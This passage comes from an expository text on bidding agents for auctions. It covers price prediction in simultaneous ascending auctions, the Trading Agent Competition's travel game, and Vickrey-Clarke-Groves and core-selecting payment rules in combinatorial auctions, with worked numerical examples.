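Uncertainty about values often removes the problem, because each prediction only has to be right on average across many auctions. Wellman and colleagues drew the example's values at random from a range in which no single auction has prices that satisfy everyone. In three out of four such settings, the procedure still found predictions of average prices that were correct when bidders used them, and in the fourth the predictions fluctuated slightly. The procedure did less well when it predicted price distributions, and those predictions never settled in the two settings with only two goods.

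### Testing strategies against each other

Wellman and colleagues used empirical game-theoretic analysis to compare strategies without a theory of equilibrium for these auctions. The researcher chooses a set of strategies, simulates auctions between combinations of them, and records each strategy's average profit in each combination. These averages form a payoff table, which the researcher can search for equilibria using standard methods.

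Suppose five bidders can each choose between straightforward bidding and a simple form of price prediction. There are six combinations, from no bidders using prediction to all five. In the simulations, a straightforward bidder always gained by switching to prediction, so the only equilibrium was for all five to use it.

The main study covered 53 strategies in a market with five agents and five goods. The goods were time slots on a shared resource such as a machine. Each agent had a job that needed between one and five slots, and finishing earlier could be worth more, up to a value of 50. An agent with too few slots to finish its job earned nothing from them, so slots were usually complements. The strategies were straightforward bidding, 20 variants of it that discounted money already committed, and 32 that used price prediction.

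Five agents can choose from 53 strategies in about 4.2 million combinations. The researchers simulated 4,457 of these, running an average of 7 million auctions for each. To check whether a strategy is an equilibrium when all five agents use it, one needs only that combination and the 52 in which a single agent switches to another strategy.

When all five agents used self-confirming distribution prediction, each earned 4.51 on average, and none could gain by switching. In every other combination that the researchers simulated, some agent could gain at least 0.13 by changing strategy. Among 16 similar markets with different numbers of agents and goods, self-confirming prediction was an exact equilibrium in six, and in the worst case an agent could gain about 5 percent by switching. In the two-good example with fixed values, the strategy generally lost money.

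This method can only compare strategies that someone has thought to include. All 53 strategies used only current prices and who was leading, so no bidder could punish a rival or infer its values from earlier bids. With only 0.1 percent of combinations simulated, other equilibria may also exist.

### Substitutes favor a simpler rule

The researchers then studied a market of five identical goods, again with five agents. Each agent valued its first unit at up to 127 and each further unit at a random amount no greater than the one before.

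Researchers have tested a simple form of demand reduction in which the agent treats each extra unit as costing a fixed penalty more than the one before. Suppose the penalty is 16 and every unit currently costs 30. The agent treats the first unit as costing 30, the second 46 and the third 62. If the three units are worth 80, 50 and 40 to it, it bids for two, whereas a straightforward bidder would bid for three.

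They compared this rule with a more sophisticated agent that predicted how the price would depend on the number of units it tried to buy. Its predictions were also self-confirming. The table shows what happened when all five agents used the same strategy.

| Strategy | Average profit | Efficiency | Gain from switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward bidding | 34.3 | 100% | 1.45 |
| Demand reduction, penalty 16 | 45.8 | 98.6% | 0.001 |
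| Self-confirming price effects | 52.1 | 93.8% | 2.86 |

The agents that predicted their own effect on prices earned the most as a group, but only because they all held back. Any one of them could earn more by bidding more aggressively. In 96 percent of the 16,542 combinations simulated, the best switch was to the demand reduction strategy with a penalty between 10 and 22.

Wellman and colleagues suggest that the sophisticated agent held back too much because it assumed it would stick with the number of units it chose, although it could reconsider every round. The simple rule also has a drawback, since its penalty of about 16 suits this market and a designer would have to find the right figure again for another.

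### The theorem for one-shot auctions

Price prediction has a firmer theoretical basis when bidders submit a single sealed bid on each good and all the auctions close at the same time. Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald (2012), in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions*, proved a theorem for this case. It assumes that bidders have independent private values, and that what a bidder wins and pays for each good depends only on its own bid and the highest rival bid. The second assumption holds under both first-price and second-price rules.

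Under these conditions, a set of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium exactly when every bidder bids optimally against a correct prediction of the highest rival bids, possibly choosing at random among equally good bids. If all bidders draw their values from the same distribution and use the same strategy, the correct prediction is self-confirming.

The theorem holds because a bidder can learn nothing about its own values from its rivals' values, and rivals' bids affect it only through the highest bid on each good. The distribution of those highest bids is therefore all it needs to know about its rivals, like *F(b)* in Friedman's formula. The argument doesn't apply to ascending auctions, where rivals can react to a bidder's early bids.

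Real predictions are never exact, so the researchers also worked out how much an error can cost. Let *g* be the largest error in the predicted probability that all prices fall below some set of levels. Let *d* measure the error in the predicted chances of winning each combination of goods, as half the sum of the differences. Let *V* be the highest value that any combination can have, and *B* the sum of the agent's bids. Then

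actual average profit ≥ predicted average profit − *d* × *V* − 2 × *g* × *B*

If *V* is 100, the bids add up to 60, and both errors are 0.01, the agent earns at most 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 less than it expects. If every bidder's predictions are this good, and bids never add up to more than 60, no bidder can gain more than 4.4 by changing its strategy.

The bound applies to joint predictions of all the prices. The repeated simulations check each good's price separately, so a close match in the simulations does not guarantee a small *g*.

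### Computing the bids

An agent with a good prediction still has to find the best bids. Wellman and colleagues used a local search that sets the bid for each good in turn to the average amount that the good would add to the value of the agent's winnings, given its other bids. In a second-price auction, each change leaves the agent at least as well off.

For example, suppose two goods are worth 30 together and nothing separately, and the highest rival bid on each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. If the agent starts by bidding 10 on each, it would win the second good half the time, so the first is worth 15 to it on average. If it bids 15 on the first, it would win that good three-quarters of the time, so it raises its bid on the second to 22.5. It is now sure to win the second good, so it bids 30 on the first, which makes it sure to win that one too, and it raises its bid on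 the second to 30. It pays 20 on average for both goods and earns 10. The result depends on the starting bids. If they had been zero, each good would have looked worthless without the other, and the agent would never have raised its bids.

In one test market, this search earned 98.8 percent of the best possible profit. Bidding each good's average marginal value without adjusting for the other bids, an approach used in the Trading Agent Competition, earned 66.1 percent.

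The researchers compared 44 strategies in five markets, some with complements and some with identical goods. Local search with self-confirming predictions was part of the equilibrium in four markets and came close in the fifth. The same approach worked well for both complements and substitutes, unlike in the ascending auctions. Predicting the highest rival bid also worked better than predicting the selling price. If a rival bids 50 and the next-highest bid is 20, the good sells for 20, but the agent would have needed to bid more than 50 to win it.

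### Budgets and activity rules

The 2008 study left out the budgets that companies have in real spectrum sales and the activity rules that make it risky to drop out of the bidding on some licenses early.

A rival's budget can remove the exposure problem. If the flexible bidder in the first example can spend only 10, the pair bidder never has to pay more than 11 for either good, so it is sure to make a profit of at least 8. Activity rules have the opposite effect, because a bidder that reduces its demand early cannot increase it again if its rivals refuse to share.

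Pacaud and colleagues built an agent that deals with budgets, activity rules, exposure and demand reduction together. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores how a game might unfold by simulating it many times. With 11 licenses there are 2,048 possible sets to bid on, so the agent considers only the 20 most promising for each bidder. It simulates a few rounds of bidding, completes the auction with a simple price-prediction strategy, and records the profit. It gradually spends more time on bids that have done well. Losses count eight times as much as gains, so the agent bids cautiously.

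The agent computes its starting price prediction by averaging over many rounds instead of replacing the prediction each time. In a version of the two-good example where the pair bidder values both goods together at 20 and the flexible bidder values either one at 12, the average settles at 10 for each good. This prediction is not self-confirming, since prices end up much lower when bidders believe it. But it keeps the pair bidder from winning only one good.

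In a two-unit test like the demand reduction example, the agent tried to win both units when the rival's budget was below 5 and only one when it was above 5. Straightforward bidding and two price-prediction strategies always tried to win both.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 auctions with four bidders, 11 licenses, random budgets, and values that could make licenses either complements or substitutes. When all four bidders used tree search, none made a loss in any auction. They earned 3.9 times as much as four bidders using self-confirming distributions, the strategy that had done best with complements in 2008. Four straightforward bidders lost money on average. Pacaud and colleagues tuned their own agent by trial, so the comparison may favor it somewhat.

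A more serious limitation is that this agent is given its rivals' values and budgets, which companies guard closely. In *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information*, Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux (2024) gave the agent only probability distributions over these values and budgets, and tried three ways of using them. The first replaces each rival with an average one. The second draws several possible sets of rivals, runs a separate search for each and picks the bid chosen most often. The third runs a single search but draws new rivals for every simulation.

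All three versions earned more than the older strategies and took less risk. The agent also learns about rivals' budgets during the auction, because a rival with outstanding bids totaling 30 must have at least 30 to spend.

### Bidding against straightforward rivals

A different approach is to assume that rivals bid straightforwardly and work out the best response. Zeroual, Akian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions*, did this for a model of the French 5G auction, which had 11 identical blocks, a starting price of 70 and steps of 3.

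Suppose a company values its first three blocks at 100, 90 and 80, and knows the price at which its rivals will leave it each number of blocks.

| Blocks | Price at which rivals leave that many | Total value | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 76 | 190 | 38 |
| 3 | 85 | 270 | 15 |

The company should ask for two blocks from the start, and the auction will end at 76. A straightforward bidder would keep asking for three until the price passed 80. It would then get two blocks at 82 each and earn only 26.

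A real company doesn't know these prices, but it sees total demand after each round. In each round, the agent weighs the profit from asking for fewer blocks now against the profit it expects if the price rises and rivals drop out. In simulations, the agent earned about 94 percent of what a perfectly informed bidder would have, compared with 88 percent for straightforward bidding. It needs to know the distribution of its rivals' values, which Zeroual and colleagues acknowledge is hard to obtain.

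It is uncertain whether real companies bid straightforwardly. Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*, tested the idea on Canada's 2023 clock auction. They estimated each company's values from its bids and simulated the auction with straightforward bidders. Four of the five companies compared won exactly the same licenses as in the real auction, and total simulated revenue was 6 percent below the actual figure.

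This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimated values came from the same bids that the simulation was meant to reproduce. The researchers had also smoothed the data to remove cases where a company cut its demand for a license and later raised it again. An earlier study of Canadian auctions found that bidders often departed from straightforward bidding.

Zeroual and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about rivals' values, the French agent's average profit does not fall if rivals ask for fewer blocks than straightforward bidders would. The proof does not cover rivals who ask for more. In auctions with several kinds of license, companies sometimes do this to keep their eligibility, bidding on licenses they do not want.

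## The Trading Agent Competition's travel market

The agents described so far bid in one kind of auction at a time. The Trading Agent Competition, first held in Boston in July 2000, tested agents that had to buy related goods in three kinds of market at once. Its travel game ran every year until 2006. The designers published how their agents worked and, in some cases, what happened when they changed only one part.

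### The game

Eight agents play each game, and each represents eight clients who want to visit a city during the same five days. *The First International Trading Agent Competition* (Stone and Greenwald, 2000) gives the value of a completed trip as $1,000, minus $100 for each day by which the arrival or departure misses the client's preferred date. Staying in the better of two hotels adds $50 to $150, and each of three kinds of entertainment adds up to $200. An agent gets nothing for a client unless it obtains a flight each way and a room in the same hotel for every night of the stay.

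The agents buy these goods in 28 markets that run at the same time.

| Good | Markets | How the price is set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 8 | The seller posts a price that moves at random, and anyone can buy any number at that price |
| Hotel rooms | 8 | Ascending auctions for 16 rooms per hotel per night. The 16 highest bids win, and all pay the 16th highest |
| Entertainment tickets | 12 | Agents start with some tickets and trade them with one another in double auctions |

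An agent's score is the value of its clients' trips minus its net spending. In one game in 2000, an agent called ATTac arranged trips worth $9,443, spent $5,364 and earned $75 by selling tickets, for a score of 4,154.

In the first year, the hotel auctions usually all closed at the end of the game, so agents could wait until then to buy flights. From 2001, one randomly chosen hotel auction closed each minute and flight prices tended to rise, so an agent that waited to learn its room prices paid more for its flights.

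### Which parts theory covers

An agent buying flights does not need to consider its rivals, because the supply is unlimited and purchases do not affect the price. It only has to decide when to buy. For an agent that needs one room, a hotel auction is close to a second-price auction, because the agent's bid sets the price only if it is the 16th highest. If that room were the only thing left to buy, bidding the room's full value would be nearly optimal.

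An agent usually needs several rooms, though, and bidding for more can raise the price of all of them, so the agent has a reason for demand reduction. It also faces the exposure problem, because a room is useless without the flights and the other nights of the stay.

Nobody has found an equilibrium for the whole game. A strategy would have to specify bids in 28 linked markets at every moment, given the agent's own clients and its beliefs about its rivals' 56 clients. ATTac's designers rejected the equilibrium approach as intractable, as Stone, Schapire and colleagues (2011) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions*. They also thought that opponents would probably not play equilibrium strategies, so an agent could do better by adapting to its opponents' bidding in earlier rounds.

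### Predict, choose, bid

Most successful agents divided the problem in the same way and repeated these steps throughout the game:

1. Predict the final price of every good.
2. Find the trips that would earn the most at those prices, given what the agent already owns.
3. Bid on each good according to its marginal value.

The second step can be very slow in general, but this game was small enough for standard optimization software. ATTac usually found the best plan in under a hundredth of a second.

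The marginal value of a good is the difference between two profits, with all other goods available at their predicted prices:

marginal value = (best profit if the agent already owns the good) − (best profit if it cannot get the good)

Suppose a client already has flights for a two-night stay, so their cost no longer matters, and the trip is worth $1,000. The agent predicts that a room at the first hotel will cost $100 on night one and $200 on night two. If the agent already owned the first night, it would buy the second and earn $800. If it could not get the first night and the other hotel were full, it would earn nothing, so the marginal value of the first night is $800.

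If the other hotel has rooms at $180 a night, the client could stay there and the agent would earn $640. The marginal values at the first hotel then fall sharply.

| Room | Best profit if owned | Marginal value, other hotel full | Marginal value, other hotel at $180 a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night one | $800 | $800 | $160 |
| Night two | $900 | $900 | $260 |

If the predictions are right, the agent wins both rooms for $300 and earns $700 either way. But when the other hotel is full, its two bids add up to $1,700 for a trip worth $1,000, so it can lose heavily if prices turn out much higher.

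In the preliminary rounds of the 2000 competition, few agents bid marginal values, but those that did generally beat the others. They bid around $1,000 for a hotel room, always won, and paid far less than they had bid. Most teams copied them for the competition itself. There were then often more than 16 such bids for the 16 rooms a hotel had each night, so prices shot up in the last moments and many scores were negative.

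ATTac planned trips around the closing prices from earlier games whenever these were higher than current prices, so it avoided the nights that tended to become expensive. It finished first, though Stone and Greenwald report that the top four agents were in a statistical tie.

### Learning prices or calculating them

The 2001 version of ATTac predicted hotel prices using a machine learning program trained on thousands of moments from past games. Each moment was described by the time remaining, the current hotel and flight prices and the order in which hotels closed. For each of 50 price levels, the program learned to estimate the probability that a room's price would rise at least that far. Together these estimates formed a probability distribution, from which the agent could draw possible prices.

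ATTac also allowed for its own effect on prices. It treated two rooms as its fair share of each auction and assumed that each extra room would raise the price of every room by 35 percent. If the predicted price was $100, it expected to pay $200 for two rooms but about $729 for four.

The University of Michigan's Walverine calculated prices without historical data by looking for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which demand equals supply when every buyer takes prices as given. Unlike in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, buyers do not consider one another's strategies or their own effect on prices.

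*Generating Trading Agent Strategies* (Reeves, 2005) describes how the agent Walverine predicts hotel prices. Walverine starts with a guess at the prices and calculates how many rooms clients would want at those prices. It knows the preferences of its own eight clients and uses the game's published odds to estimate demand from the other 56. It then raises the price of any room that more than 16 clients want, lowers the price of any room that too few want, and repeats this up to 300 times. Because rooms are complements, an exact equilibrium may not exist, but the procedure usually comes close.

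To adjust for risk, Walverine then assumed a small chance that one hotel's price would reach at least $400 and at least twice the predicted price, which usually led it to plan shorter trips. When bidding, it estimated the distribution of rival bids and chose the bid with the highest expected profit, taking into account that its bid might set the price for all its rooms.

### Comparing the predictions

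*Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) compares agents' predictions of hotel prices with the actual prices in 60 semifinal and final games from the 2002 competition. After the competition, the researchers asked the teams for the predictions their agents had made at the start of each game, and 16 of the 19 teams replied. One measure was how much more an agent would have earned per client if it had chosen trips with perfect knowledge of hotel prices, so lower is better.

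Most teams predicted hotel prices using averages from earlier games. The three best predictors were Walverine, the 2001 version of ATTac and an agent from Oracle's Indian office, which were also the only ones that used flight prices. Cheap flights on a given day attract travelers, which pushes up hotel prices for that part of the week. The researchers removed information from Walverine to see how much using flight prices mattered.

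| Information Walverine used | Loss per client from imperfect prediction |
|---|---|
| Flight prices and its own clients | $38.0 |
| Flight prices only | $38.6 |
| Its own clients only | $47.9 |
| Neither | $49.1 |

Walverine's and ATTac's price forecasts were about equally accurate, even though Walverine's method assumes that buyers don't influence prices, which is false with eight agents. A designer can therefore get good forecasts from theory before there are any records of past games, if the buyers' preferences are known as well as they were in this game.

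In test games among versions of Walverine, reducing the loss by $1 per client raised an agent's score by about 9 to 12 points. At that rate, using flight prices would add roughly 90 to 115 points, more than three times the 28-point winning margin in the 2002 final. In the tournament, however, accuracy explained little of the variation in scores, because the agents differed in many other ways.

### Why average prices mislead

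An agent that has a distribution of prices can go wrong in two ways if it calculates marginal values using only the average of each price.

An agent that bids using average prices ignores its freedom to change its plans. Suppose a two-night stay is worth $1,000, the auction for the first night is about to close, and the second night is equally likely to cost $200 or $1,200. An agent using the average price of $700 would bid $300 for the first night. But it would buy the second night only at $200, gaining $800 before the cost of the first night, and would give up the trip at $1,200. The first night is therefore worth $400 on average. ATTac allowed for this by drawing many sets of prices, calculating the night's marginal value under each, and bidding the average of those values.

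The other error affects auctions that close at the same time, and averaging marginal values does not remove it. Suppose a client needs one room for one night, worth $500, and each of two hotels will charge either $60 or $140, independently and with equal probability. Without a room at one hotel, the client would pay $100 on average at the other, so each room has a marginal value of $100. The table compares bidding $100 on both rooms with bidding $500 on only one.

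| Prices | Chance | Profit from $100 on both | Average profit from $500 on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $60 | 25% | $380 | $440 |
| One $60, one $140 | 50% | $440 | $400 |
| Both $140 | 25% | $0 | $360 |
| Average | | $315 | $400 |

The agent that bids on both rooms sometimes buys two and sometimes none. Each bid would make sense if the agent could learn whether it had won that room before deciding about the other. Greenwald (2012) argues in *Bidding under Uncertainty* that bidding expected marginal values is optimal in sequential auctions, and shows that it can fail in simultaneous auctions even when the agent knows the prices in advance.

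In early tests, marginal-value bidding with full price distributions gave ATTac, RoxyBot and Walverine no overall advantage over using average prices, and RoxyBot and Walverine did better with averages. Wellman and colleagues suspected that the agents were calculating as if they would know all prices before making their later decisions.

### RoxyBot's sampled scenarios

RoxyBot, from Brown University, took part from the competition's first year but did not win until 2006. *RoxyBot-06* (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014) describes the winning version, which evaluated all its bids together instead of one good at a time.

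It began by drawing 56 random clients to stand in for its rivals' clients. It then simulated an ascending auction, raising the price of every room that too many clients wanted until demand no longer exceeded supply. The resulting prices made up one scenario. After repeating this many times, it searched for the set of bids that would earn the most on average across the scenarios. In the two-hotel example, it would compare the plans in the table and bid on only one room.

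The method, known as sample average approximation, gets closer to the best bids as the number of scenarios grows, but RoxyBot had only seconds to calculate. With few scenarios, it could also bid too low, because bidding above the highest price in its sample brought no gain in any scenario. With 49 scenarios and accurate predictions, each kind of room has a 2 percent chance of costing more than it does in any scenario. The chance of having bid enough for all eight kinds is then 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent. The designers therefore added scenarios in which one price was set to its highest possible value.

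Greenwald and colleagues compared two versions of scenario bidding with six rules based on marginal values. All the agents used the same price predictions, already had their flights, traded no tickets and made one round of hotel bids. Some of the rules chose a set of rooms and bid only on those, which also prevents an agent from buying two rooms for one client. Over 1,000 games in which the agents' bids set the prices, the two versions of scenario bidding scored highest. They were also among the best when a simulation set the prices independently of the bids.

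This is better evidence for the bidding method than the tournament, because the agents differed only in how they bid. But the test left out the game's closing sequence, in which agents can revise their bids as the hotel auctions close one by one. RoxyBot itself planned as if all the hotel auctions were about to close.

### What the scores prove

The table shows three of the finals.

| Year | Games in the final | Winner | Runner-up |
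|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 24 | livingagents, 3,670 | ATTac, 3,622 |
| 2002 | 32 | WhiteBear, 3,413 | SouthamptonTAC, 3,385 |
| 2006 | 165 | RoxyBot, 4,032 | Walverine, 4,032 |

The 2001 winner, livingagents, was much simpler than ATTac. It worked out its bids at the start of the game and never reconsidered them. Its clients were easier to satisfy, and when the organizers adjusted the scores for this, ATTac came out ahead by 60 points. Scores in a single game could differ by far more than that, as in the last game of the final, when livingagents scored 4,626 and ATTac 3,979.

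Software faults also affected results. In 2002 ATTac had the best score over the 440 games of the seeding round but finished sixth of eight in its 14-game semifinal, probably because of a bug introduced when the team changed computers. The team entered ATTac again in 2003 with its 2001 predictions, and it won.

RoxyBot beat Walverine by 0.22 points in 2006. On the final day, it did better than Walverine on flights and entertainment but spent more on hotels. Its designers had also changed it after the first day so that it could delay buying flights whose prices were falling. The win shows that the whole agent was competitive, but it is little evidence of how well scenario bidding works for hotels.

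Even a long tournament measures performance only against the agents that entered. Bidding $1,000 for a room worked well in 2000 until most agents did it. SouthamptonTAC adapted to its competition by classifying recent games as competitive, semi-competitive or non-competitive and using different price forecasts for each. *Designing Bidding Strategies for Autonomous Trading Agents* (He, 2004), the thesis that describes this agent, concludes that no strategy is best in all auctions and reports tests of the agent against varying mixes of cautious and risk-seeking opponents.

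The game also gave each agent an exact list of what its clients wanted and what every trip was worth to them. Stone and colleagues acknowledged that a real travel agent would first have to find this out, and that the clients themselves might not know.

### What later work took from the game

Because an agent's performance depends on its opponents, Walverine's designers used empirical game-theoretic analysis to compare versions of their agent with different settings. Eight players can choose too many combinations of strategies to analyze them all, so Reeves approximated the game with a smaller one in which fewer players chose strategies. The team used this method to select its 2005 entry, which was one of that year's two top scorers.

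In 2003 the organizers added a supply-chain game in which agents buy components and sell computers. Pardoe and Stone (2008) describe a separate price-prediction contest, added later, in *The 2007 TAC SCM Prediction Challenge*. Every participant had to forecast current and future prices in the same situations from past games, so a team's result did not depend on how well its agent bid.

Research on bidding rules also continued outside the competition and led to the local search for simultaneous one-shot auctions. In the two-hotel example, that search would bid $500 on one room and nothing on the other, because a second room would add no value.

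## Combinatorial auctions with package bids

In a combinatorial auction, the pair bidder that lost money on two separate goods could have offered 30 for both and nothing for either alone. It would then have won both or paid nothing. Buyers and sellers have used these auctions for school milk in Chile, bus routes in London and radio spectrum in many countries.

### Choosing winners and valuing packages

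Each bidder submits a list of packages with an amount for each, and can usually win at most one of them. The auctioneer looks for the combination of non-overlapping bids with the highest total. Suppose Ann offers 8 for goods A and B, Ben 7 for B and C, Cara 5 for C, and Dan 4 for A. Ann and Cara win because their bids total 13, compared with 11 for Ben and Dan.

Finding the best combination of bids to accept is NP-hard in general, though computers can do it for sales of modest size. Bidding is also difficult because *m* goods form 2ᵐ − 1 packages, which means 7 for three goods and 1,048,575 for twenty. If values follow no pattern, the information the auctioneer needs to find the best allocation may grow exponentially with the number of goods. In practice bidders report values for a small selection of packages, so an agent's designer has to decide which ones the agent should value.

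### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends the second-price auction to packages. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total for everyone else:

payment = (highest total of the others' bids if this bidder were absent) − (total of the others' winning bids)

Suppose a large bidder offers 10 for A and B together, one small bidder offers 10 for A, and another offers 10 for B. The small bidders win, with a total of 20. Without the first small bidder, the best total would be 10. With it, the others' winning bids also total 10, from the second small bidder. The first small bidder therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and so does the second.

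Under this rule, bidding one's true values is a dominant strategy. A bidder's profit is its value for what it wins, plus the others' winning bids, minus an amount that depends only on the others' bids. The auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximizes the bidder's reported value plus the others' bids. When a bidder reports its true values, the auctioneer therefore chooses the allocation that maximizes that bidder's profit.

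Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, explain that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is essentially the only rule that makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, allocates goods efficiently and charges losers nothing. To bid optimally under VCG, an agent needs to know only its owner's value for each package, just as it needs only its owner's value for the item in a single-item second-price auction.

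A company with a limited budget may have no bid that is best whatever its rivals do. In one example, a company values one license at $1 billion and two at $2 billion but can bid at most $1.2 billion. A rival bids $800 million for one license, and a third company bids either nothing or $1.1 billion for one. If the third company bids nothing, the first should bid less than $400 million for a single license, so that its package bid wins both. If the third company bids $1.1 billion, the first should bid more than $800 million for a single license.

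### Why sellers avoid the rule

The seller in the small example received nothing, although the large bidder had offered 10. Ausubel and Milgrom give a similar example with two spectrum licenses and three companies that would each pay $2 billion, and they regard the low revenue as decisive against VCG for most purposes. More competition can even reduce revenue, since the first small bidder would have to pay 10 if the second stayed away.

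The rule also rewards collusion and bidding under false names. Suppose the two small bidders value their goods at only 3 each, so the large bidder should win. If both bid 10, they win and pay nothing. A single bidder could do the same by entering under two names. None of these problems can arise if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, but sellers want package bids mainly because some goods are complements.

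The US Federal Communications Commission used VCG payments in part of the incentive auction it completed in 2017. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) reports that some winners paid zero for packages on which losers had bid competitively.

### Core-selecting payments and free riding

Most sellers instead charge winners their full bids or use a core-selecting rule. Payments are in the core if no group of bidders has offered the seller more than the winners are paying. In the small example, the large bidder's offer of 10 means the small bidders must pay at least 10 between them.

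Many totals and splits satisfy this. The nearest-Vickrey rule, common in spectrum sales, picks the lowest total allowed and then the split closest to the VCG payments. With two small bidders, it adds half the shortfall to each bidder's VCG payment. In the example, the VCG payments are zero and the shortfall is 10, so each pays 5.

Suppose the first small bidder offers 4 instead of 10. The small bidders still win, with 14 against 10. The VCG payments become 0 and 6, which leaves a shortfall of 4, so the final payments are 2 and 8. The first bidder pays 3 less than before, and the second pays 3 more. In this range, each unit the first bidder takes off its bid lowers its payment by half a unit. But if both small bidders cut their bids to 4, their total is only 8 and the large bidder wins.

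An agent therefore again needs beliefs about its rivals, including the rival whose high bid it would like to exploit. Economists call exploiting a rival's high bid free riding, and how much an agent gains from it depends on the payment rule. *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2010) compares several rules using bids of 6 and 8 from the small bidders and 10 from the large one.

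| Payment rule | Bidder offering 6 pays | Bidder offering 8 pays |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 2 | 4 |
| Nearest-Vickrey | 4 | 6 |
| Nearest-bid | 4 | 6 |
| Proxy | 5 | 5 |
| First-price | 6 | 8 |

The nearest-bid rule starts from the winners' own bids and refunds the excess in equal parts. The proxy rule simulates an ascending auction in which programs bid for all the bidders, up to the limits they stated, and the small bidders' prices rise together until the large bidder gives up. It comes from *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001), which showed that if everyone bids straightforwardly in such an auction, the seller receives the lowest revenue that the core allows.

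### The local-global model

Most of what theorists know about equilibrium under these rules comes from a model with two goods and three bidders. Two local bidders want one good each, and a global bidder wants only the pair. Suppose all values are drawn independently and uniformly, between 0 and 100 for each local bidder and between 0 and 200 for the global bidder. Under the VCG and core-selecting rules in the table, except first-price, the global bidder should bid its value, because when it wins it pays the sum of the local bids.

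Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, solved this model for the nearest-Vickrey rule. Consider a local bidder with value *v* that raises its bid *b* by 1. The extra 1 turns a loss into a win with probability 1/200, and the bidder then earns *v* − *b*. It also adds half a unit to the payment whenever the global bidder's value lies between *b* and the sum of the local bids, which has a probability of *E*/200, where *E* is the other local bidder's average bid. The two effects balance when

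*v* − *b* = *E*/2

The amount of shading is therefore the same at every value. When both local bidders shade this way, the amount is 17.2, so a local bidder with a value of 60 bids 42.8 and one with a value below 17.2 bids zero. The auction achieves 98 percent of VCG's efficiency and 91 percent of its revenue.

Ausubel and Baranov derived formulas for the other rules. The table shows the resulting bids.

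| Payment rule | Value 30 | Value 60 | Value 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Nearest-Vickrey | 12.8 | 42.8 | 72.8 |
| Nearest-bid | 16.3 | 35.7 | 59.8 |
| Proxy | 0 | 48.9 | 89.5 |

Under the proxy rule, a local bidder with a low value usually pays its whole bid and the other local bidder pays the rest, so the low-value bidder bids as if in a first-price auction. A local bidder with a high value expects to pay the rest, in which case its own bid doesn't affect its payment. An agent designed for one payment rule would bid badly under another, even though all of the rules produce payments in the core.

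An agent facing the nearest-Vickrey rule loses surprisingly little by bidding its full value. If its rivals play equilibrium, it loses about 0.7 on average, while local bidders earn about 13 on average. The loss is small because the extra wins partly make up for the higher payments. Truthful bidding is a reasonable default if the designer knows nothing about rivals' values.

Goeree and Lien also proved that core-selecting rules cannot always produce outcomes in the core relative to bidders' true values. The payments are in the core relative to the bids, but bidders shade their bids. If bidders' values are private and independent, any auction whose equilibrium outcome is always in the true core must give everyone the same profit as VCG. No such auction exists if the VCG outcome is not in the core.

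Ausubel and Baranov think core-selecting rules are still worth using in spectrum sales. They expect local bidders' values to be correlated there, since two companies may plan to offer the same service in different regions. The table compares independent local values with the extreme case in which the two local values are always identical.

| Payment rule | Revenue, independent | Revenue, identical | Higher-value side wins, independent | Higher-value side wins, identical |
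|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 58.3 | 50.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest-Vickrey | 53.3 | 51.9 | 84% | 83% |
| Proxy | 53.6 | 66.7 | 87% | 100% |
| First-price | 54.7 | 54.1 | 88% | 90% |

When local bidders have identical values, neither has a stronger partner to exploit under the proxy rule, and bidding full value is an equilibrium. Other equilibria also exist, including one in which one local bidder bids its value and the other bids zero. Adding local bidders and goods also makes free riding worse.

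### Bidding on goods the bidder does not want

An agent with several acceptable packages could shade every bid by the same amount. Milgrom and Day (2007), in *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions*, proved that, whatever the rivals bid, shading by some uniform amount is a best response in any core-selecting auction. The right amount depends on the rivals' bids, however, and an agent that has to guess them can sometimes do better by bidding for goods that are worthless to it.

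*The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (Bosshard and Seuken, 2020) gives an example using the nearest-Vickrey rule. The global bidder always values the pair of goods A and B at 100. The first local bidder values A at 0 or 120, and the second values B at 0 or 80, each with equal probability. Ties go to the local bidders.

If the local bidders bid only on the goods they want, each bids 50 when its value is high. They win when both values are high and pay 50 each. When the first local bidder's value is high, it therefore has a 50% chance of earning 70, for an average profit of 35. If it bid 100 instead, it would win even when the other bids nothing, but it would pay 75 whenever both values are high, and its average profit would fall to 32.5.

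The first local bidder can do better by offering 50 for A alone or 100 for A and B together. If the second local bidder bids 50, the auctioneer accepts the bid for A alone and the first bidder pays 50. If the second bids nothing, the auctioneer accepts the bid for the pair, and the first bidder pays 100 for a good worth 120 to it. Its average profit rises to 35 + 10 = 45. With only simple bids, its average profit would be more than a fifth lower.

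The trick works because the auctioneer has promised to find the combination of bids with the highest total, and that combination can change when the partner bids. The first bidder can therefore make its own bid depend on whether the partner has bid, without knowing if it has. Bosshard and Seuken proved that, in a class of local-global auctions, simple bids can never form an equilibrium under either first-price or nearest-Vickrey payments. In the worst case, a bidder who wants one good may have to bid on exponentially many packages to earn the most it can.

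These results are worst cases and small examples, and nobody has measured the typical gain in real sales. The manipulation also requires a good estimate of how the rivals' bids vary together. Even so, a designer who has the software bid only on packages the owner wants rules out some profitable strategies.

### Computing equilibria with a checked error

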